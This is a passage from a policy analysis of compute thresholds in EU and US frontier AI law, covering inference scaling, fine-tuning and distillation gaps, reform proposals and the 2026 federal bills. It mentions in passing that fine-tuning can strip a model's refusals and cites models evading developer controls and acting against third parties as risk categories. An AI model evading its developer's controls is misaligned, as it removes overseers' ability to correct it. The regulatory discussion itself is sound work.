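Epoch AI and Ord disagree about how long such training will need little compute. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. Neither disputes that inference is often a more efficient use of extra compute. The operations that a training-compute threshold doesn't count may therefore be the most productive ones.

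Developers can also feed the results of inference back into training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The program used search to play games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and the improved network played the next games. If an AI company did this with a language model, the European Commission would count the compute used to produce the model's attempts. It would not count the compute used to train a separate model that scores them, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers gave such a model much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

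Measuring pre-training by its results has the same weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of successive OpenAI models, a measure of how well they predict unseen text, and suggested that companies use it to set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's figures but pointed out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

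### Most new Claude models are below 10^26

Reductions in training compute matter more for the American thresholds than for the European one. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a post on X by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take to train. According to him, most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and some had used considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

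Anthropic said in a statement recorded on Willison's blog (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Under the state laws, Anthropic therefore owes no transparency or incident reports for most of its new models, though it has other duties if it has trained any larger model. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That is hard to check because, as he acknowledged, Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

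His statement didn't explain how Anthropic counts. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification on X that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. The European Commission also counts the generation of private synthetic data, which can be a large part of the total, so a Claude model could be below 10^26 by Anthropic's method and above it by the Commission's.

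The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. He reasoned that if the first version of Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP, and training methods have since become about three times more efficient, as he guessed, a developer could now train an equally able model with 10^26 FLOP. Another such improvement would put that model well below the state thresholds.

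Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic used about 3×10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models, but lowered the estimate after the statement. Outsiders often base their estimates on the chips that a company probably used, but they also have to guess the number format. Most chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform about 4.4 times as many. The same chips running for the same number of weeks can therefore give very different totals.

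Public estimates for the leading models disagree by at least as much. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both men may be right, since Sacks was talking about the industry's largest models and McCandlish about most of Anthropic's. Both had an interest in their figures, since Sacks was arguing against a lower threshold for American law, while Anthropic supports one and likes to present its training as efficient.

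McCandlish's claim is better grounded, because Anthropic knows its own training runs and revealed a competitive secret to make it. The claim also casts doubt on projections based on outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's, the state laws cover fewer models than legislators were told to expect.

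The hardware needed is modest too. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 116 days at 50% utilisation. That cluster is a fifth of the size at which companies had to report one under Executive Order 14110, so a company could now train a frontier model without crossing either of the order's general thresholds.

### The EU threshold covers more models every year

The EU has the opposite problem. About 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. That forecast also depends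 on estimates of what companies will spend, so McCandlish's statement is a reason to expect the lower end.

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to update the figure, which reflected the technology of 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation described the rules, so the Commission began using its enforcement powers that month with the original number. A company planning a training run has a reasonable interest in the threshold staying the same.

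Whether 10^25 FLOP is now too low or too high a threshold depends on what the law is meant to measure. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by 2 to 6 times a year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 using between 5×10^22 and 1.3×10^24 FLOP. If the 2023 model's abilities were dangerous in themselves, the threshold now misses many models that have them. But if the law targets the most advanced models of the day, as Article 51 does, a model that merely crosses 10^25 in 2026 may be well behind the leaders and need not pose systemic risk.

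California's law refers to mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, which are absolute harms. A model doesn't become less able to help with a biological weapon because a competitor has released a better one. Yet California has the higher threshold, so its law is more likely to miss a model that can do this.

Changing the EU threshold would also affect weights that already exist. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the presumption would probably stop applying to M and to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, even though the weights and their users would be the same. The Commission could still designate either model by decision. Lowering the threshold would give some developers duties for models they had trained years earlier and might no longer have staff working on.

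### Hooker's objection and the first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Hooker objects that many techniques "dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds", and gives inference as one of the main examples.

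Heim and Koessler defended training compute only as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other metrics. Flagging a harmless model does little damage, because closer tests will clear it. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then has a duty to test it. The evidence about models below the threshold therefore counts more against the filter than the growing number of models above it.

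By that standard, 10^26 FLOP has become a poor threshold on its own. Epoch AI defended compute thresholds partly because the strongest models would probably keep coming from the largest training budgets. That may still be true of the best model at any moment. But if models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the state laws miss some of the models that legislators had in mind. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter had worried that companies would deliberately optimise their models to stay under a threshold. Anthropic's account suggests that ordinary progress in training can produce the same result.

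The EU's threshold of 10^25 works better. McCandlish expects it to cover more Claude models, which implies that a good number of them lie between the two thresholds. Raising the EU threshold to exclude less capable models would therefore also exclude some of the most capable ones, because both now take similar amounts of compute. However, the EU burdens providers of harmless models more than Heim and Koessler intended, because all the systemic-risk duties apply to them from the start.

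Inference is a harder problem for the filter, and changing the threshold doesn't solve it. Extra inference improves models on both sides of a threshold, so training compute would still roughly separate stronger models from weaker ones if everyone used the same amount of inference compute per answer. But users use different amounts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that the assumptions behind training thresholds may be breaking down. The developer of a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP can correctly report that it is below the EU threshold, yet a customer who runs it a dozen times on the same problem may get results as good as M's.

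## Proposals for closing the gaps

Current thresholds impose no duty on people who store or run a copy of M, and often none on people who train it further. Reformers would change what the law counts, what a model must be able to do to be covered, which companies the law binds, or which acts with the weights create a duty.

To compare the proposals, suppose three parties already have M's file. A repository stores an unchanged copy. The Milan company trains M further, using 30% of the compute used for its original training. A bug hunter spends about $100 running M 10,000 times on one question, hoping to find a flaw in a widely used program.

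### Changing what the law counts

#### A total that follows the weights

The most direct fix is to require anyone who trains a model further to add their own operations to those of every earlier developer. They would be subject to the duties if the total passed the threshold. The AI Office's 2025 draft contained such a rule, which would have covered the Ghent company.

M already exceeds the EU threshold, so without a minimum for added compute, this rule would make anyone who fine-tuned M even briefly a systemic-risk provider. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% could serve as the minimum. For M, this is 7.5×10^24 FLOP, which costs $9 million to $42 million. The Milan company would then owe the duties, but hobbyists would not.

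Modifiers can only add to a total they know, so lawmakers would have to make developers publish the training compute along with the weights. An open-weight developer would need to add only one line to a document, though competitors could learn something about its methods from the figure. In the EU, the Milan company's duties would no longer depend on whether M's developer answers a question about M's training compute.

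#### A discount for reuse

Distillation needs a different calculation, because counting all of the teacher's compute would put a phone-sized student in the same class as M. A regulator could count a tenth of it. A strong student trained with 4×10^24 FLOP on M's answers would then total 9×10^24, still under the EU threshold. The weaker phone-sized student, trained with 10^21 FLOP, would total about 5×10^24, halfway to the threshold, with almost all of it from M's training.

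Multiplying the student's own operations by the factor by which distillation cuts compute gives more sensible results. The larger student would then count as at least 10^25 FLOP and the phone-sized one as 10^22 at most. The regulator wouldn't need the teacher's total, which is often secret. But there is little evidence for any particular factor, and developers would have to admit to the distillation, which a company that had copied a competitor's model through fake accounts would be unlikely to do.

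#### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord considered adding inference compute to the count but saw a basic problem. Existing thresholds pick out dangerous models, whereas a total that included inference would depend on how each user ran the model. Identical copies of M could then be regulated on one customer's machine and exempt on another's.

His tentative alternative still applies the test to the model. It would keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one (he suggested 10^24) for models whose developers had trained them to make good use of heavy inference. M would come under American rules if its developer had trained it this way. A modifier who added such training later would also produce a covered model, however little compute that training used. The bug hunter would still have no duties, but someone would have had to examine the model beforehand.

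This rule would cover far more developers. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.2 million to $5.6 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university project can afford. As reasoning training becomes standard, the lower threshold would apply to almost every serious language model. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated, with fewer clear cutoffs. Someone would have to judge whether a round of reinforcement learning had taught a model to use inference well.

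#### A cap on post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty with a separate cap on post-training, which is all training after the pre-training run. The cap would prohibit post-training beyond a set limit, whereas the thresholds described so far let a company continue as long as it reports and tests.

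A cap of 10^23 FLOP would equal 0.2% of M's training compute, and that much compute costs $120,000 to $560,000. It would apply to whoever did the training, so the Milan company would exceed it by a factor of 150. The repository and the bug hunter would be unaffected because they train nothing.

| What someone does to M | Extra compute | Covered by the one-third criterion? | By a 15% limit? | By a cap of 10^23? |
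|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it for a help desk | 10^21 | No | No | No |
| Trains it on 800,000 worked solutions from a stronger model | 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Trains it on technical material about pathogens | 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Gives it reasoning training with 10% of M's compute | 5×10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Trains it as the Milan company did | 1.5×10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row applies DeepSeek's recipe for its distilled models to a model of M's size. It may be the most effective item in the table for the compute it uses. No limit in the table would cover it or the removal of refusals.

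A cap would also be hard to enforce. The 16 chips that run one copy of M could perform 10^23 operations in about five months at half their peak speed, and inspectors looking for large clusters would miss them. Companies that obeyed the cap would lose a great deal. Improving someone else's open weights is one of the cheaper ways for a small company to compete, and M's own developer could do very little reinforcement learning. University researchers would mostly stay under 10^23 anyway, because few have half a million dollars for a single run.

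### Testing what a model can do

The EU's power to designate a model and the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 are both capability triggers. For existing weights, the difficulty is deciding who tests a copy and when.

An unchanged copy has the same abilities as the original, so the repository wouldn't need to test anything. One public body could test each important open-weight model and publish the result for everyone who holds a copy. It would have to repeat the test, perhaps yearly, because better agent software and cheaper inference raise what the same weights can do. Giving M 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 questions would cost about $7,000 to $13,000 in chip rental. Staff who can write good tests for cyberattacks or biology would cost much more, but only one body would have to do the work for each model.

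This arrangement fails for modified versions, because each has different weights. Testing 80,000 of them, the number of Llama variants on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, would cost more than $500 million a round if they were all as large as M. A regulator would have to screen them first. Repositories could run a cheap automatic comparison with the original and refer only the versions whose answers had changed a lot, along the lines that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested. Versions that were never uploaded would escape the screening.

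Testing capacity is a limit even without the modifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one plan for mandatory testing before release, argues that such a requirement can be enforced only as far as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has the capacity to test. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for five companies that each release a few models a year.

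Ansari also reports Watson's suggestion to replace the single number with a weighted score of several factors that make a model capable. This score could include tool use and inference, but it would also give developers more to dispute.

Open-weight developers have the most to lose from a capability trigger, because the test must come before publication and a model that fails cannot be published. Outside researchers would then be unable to get the weights of the models whose dangers most need study, unless the law gave them another means of access.

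### Binding large companies

A law can also regulate a company based on its size or research spending, regardless of which models it trains. The Carnegie Endowment has published a paper on this approach, called entity-based regulation. It suits a company like Anthropic because, according to McCandlish, most of its 2026 models are below the state threshold. A rule based on research spending would cover all of the company's models. The rule would also cover a powerful model that a company used only to design the next one, and would avoid disputes over whether to count synthetic data.

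Old models would remain covered as long as their developer stayed large. If M's developer met the spending test in 2032, it would still have to consider how people were using M.

However, none of the three holders of M's file would have duties. A repository may have high revenue, but it doesn't develop models. The Milan company's training run cost little by the standards of the largest AI companies, and the bug hunter spent $100. Someone who copies weights avoids the research spending that such a law would measure. Entity-based regulation therefore places no burden on small open-weight developers and universities, but it also misses anyone who gets a strong model cheaply.

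A rule about companies works best as an addition to a rule about models. A law that applied only to companies meeting both tests would cover fewer developers than a law using either test alone.

### Duties that come with the weights

#### Holding and transferring

The United States has twice regulated people who hold model weights, through the possession reports under Executive Order 14110 and the export control on weights that ended in November 2026. Neither measure imposed a duty on holders of published weights. Requiring everyone who downloads M to register would produce a long list of law-abiding people and miss criminals, who wouldn't sign up. The bug hunter could still run M on two rented servers without telling anyone.

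A duty on hosts would be easier to enforce because a few large repositories and cloud companies serve most users. The duty could require a repository to check, before listing a model above the threshold, that the developer has published a test report and a compute total. It could also require the repository to take down a file when a regulator orders it. The cost would be modest for a big platform but could force a volunteer-run one to close, and uploaders could move to hosts in other countries.

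An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to have written policies for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Developers would have had to report safety incidents involving modified versions of their models, but only versions in their own "custody, control, or possession". That limit is sensible, because a developer can't monitor a version it doesn't have. It also means nobody would report incidents with other people's versions of an open-weight model.

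When people only run a model, the duties would have to fall on whoever supplies the computing power. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on running models, and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The result depends on the provider cooperating and the user having only modest skill. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs models itself. Fine-tuning also removes controls built into the model, though controls on the provider's platform can survive.

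If the bug hunter used M through a cloud service, the provider could notice thousands of attempts to break one program. But it would have to read customers' requests, which would seriously reduce their privacy, and legitimate security researchers would look the same as criminals.

#### Modifying

The most contested proposal is to regulate downstream developers directly, by placing some duty on everyone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters a strong model. Supporters argue that only the modifier knows what data went in, as with the stranger who trains M on pathogen research, so nobody else will assess the new version if the modifier doesn't.

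One argument against placing such duties on modifiers is that a regulator couldn't check tens of thousands of them. Most make harmless changes with little money, and a duty to assess catastrophic risk would stop many useful projects, such as a hospital adapting M to its own records. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to assess that risk. People who would remove a model's safeguards on purpose are the least likely to file the required paperwork.

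According to Ansari's summary, Williams and co-authors concluded that voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers, such as M's, should come before direct regulation of modifiers. They still regard downstream developers as an essential part of the chain.

An upstream duty could require M's developer to remove the refusals itself, fine-tune the model on some hazardous material, and publish the weights only if the modified model's risk was tolerable. This would cover much of what modifiers do cheaply, and one company with the right expertise would do the work. But the open-weight developer would pay to test for risks that strangers create, while a company that kept its weights private could avoid most of the expense. Applied strictly, the duty would amount to a ban on publishing strong models, since no developer can show that every possible modification is safe.

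Lawmakers could add a narrow duty for modifiers that depends on the training data instead of the compute. Anyone who further trained a model above the threshold on specialised material about pathogens or chemical weapons would have to test the new version before sharing it. Modifying a model for a help desk or a hospital would not trigger the duty. Executive Order 14110 similarly set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hazardous training material would be difficult to define, and academic biologists would bear most of the burden, so the duty would need a quick route for approved laboratories.

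### The federal bills of 2026

At the start of December, Congress had three serious proposals before it, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the newsletter Transformer, compares the three congressional proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

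| Text | Who tests | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | By blocking release, or by emergency order |
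| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By asking a federal court for an order |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the first version of the bill on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They took it from the frontier-oversight part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

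The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, so it did not cover M, however large M's developer was. The total included fine-tuning and other changes that "the developer applies" to an earlier model, which left the same doubt about modifiers as the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) omitted those words and described a total that included any later substantial modification, which favours counting someone else's modifications together with the original run. But the bill defined a frontier developer as someone who had trained a model with the required amount of compute, which weighs against combining them.

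Three clauses were better suited to existing weights than anything in the state laws:

- Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, was a critical safety incident in itself, even if nobody had been hurt.
- Publishing the weights of an existing model was an example of a "substantial modification". M2's developer could not sell access for two years, then put the file online, and treat this as nothing new.
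- The Commerce Department had to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, whereas the states leave each large developer to write its own.

The bill also required large developers to cover all their frontier models in their safety frameworks and to undergo an independent audit each year. A developer was large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending had further duties. Adding a spending test improved on California's revenue test, but because a developer had to meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $3 billion and had no revenue was still not large.

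Commerce had to review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If developers were training dangerous models with less and less compute, the department would have needed a new act of Congress to lower the thresholds. These provisions would have imposed no duty on the repository or the bug hunter, even if they had held M2 instead of M.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. (A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.)

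Requiring approval before release is a powerful check on a model that nobody outside the company has yet. Refusal can't work once a model's weights are public, so a regulator should look harder at a request to publish weights than at a request to open a chatbot. M is already public, and approval can't undo that. The Milan company would need approval only if its version counted as a new advanced model, and it would then have to explain a pre-training run it hadn't carried out. People who only store or run an approved model wouldn't need to apply.

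Licensing burdens open-weight developers most, because a regulator can only approve or refuse the release of their weights. A company that sells access can instead offer the regulator conditions, such as monitoring or a limited group of customers.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Maloy is the only Republican named on any of the three current bills.

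Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Testing before internal use would close the gap in the EU rules for a model that a company keeps for its own research. CAISI could also require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include training compute. It could therefore presumably cap post-training compute without a treaty, though only for the companies the law covers.

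The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could follow existing weights further than anything else in the three bills. If the bug hunter's copy of M broke into somebody else's system without being told to, the victim might sue M's developer. Whether the suit succeeded would depend on how the final text treats copies outside the developer's control and versions altered by others, such as the Milan company.

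Making developers liable for harm caused by copies of their published models would give them a strong reason to test a model properly before publishing it. It could also make publishing too risky for developers without much money, since they could not supervise the copies or insure cheaply against the harm. Limiting liability to harms that pre-release testing would have revealed seems fairer, and it would protect a university that published a research model in good faith.

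Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. During that period developers could publish more powerful models that no halting order could reach.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal became public in October, when Politico obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce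 Department. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

An order could cover use as well as release, so it might in principle apply to model M even years after publication. In practice, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and the court's order would stop known companies but not private users.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft contained no standards or licences for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would have required a court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that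 it did not require the court to consider the harm from not issuing the order.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Commerce could never have set its own standards. Hashim did say that its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

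### A threshold of 10^25 in American law

Anthropic also wants American law to apply from 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. David Sacks objects that this would raise costs and cover small firms, EconoTimes reported. The new threshold would be a hundredth of his estimate of the compute used to train leading models.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12 million to $56 million today, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and more companies will cross the threshold as prices fall. Many of them will have no compliance department, including some that publish their weights and earn little from the models.

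Anthropic's side can answer that the present threshold misses models at the frontier, as McCandlish's statement shows for Anthropic's own models. A size test can address most of the concern about small firms. If a company's only large run took 10^25 FLOP, and that run accounted for the same share of research computing that Denain and Wu found elsewhere, all of the company's research computing would cost roughly $50 million to $600 million. That is well below the $1 billion that would have made it a large developer under the July version of FRONTIER. It would owe incident reports and perhaps a short notice, but not the framework or the yearly audit.

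10^25 is the better threshold if the duties for the lowest tier are that light, because companies that sell in Europe already have to measure their training compute against it. If Congress applied the full set of duties to everyone above 10^25, as the EU does, Sacks's objection would be much harder to answer, and the burden would fall first on open-weight start-ups and university consortia.

Lowering the threshold would bring M's developer under American law for the first time. The Milan company would then be a frontier developer on either reading of the state definitions, because it used 1.5×10^25 operations of its own. The repository and the bug hunter would still have no duties, because neither has trained a model.
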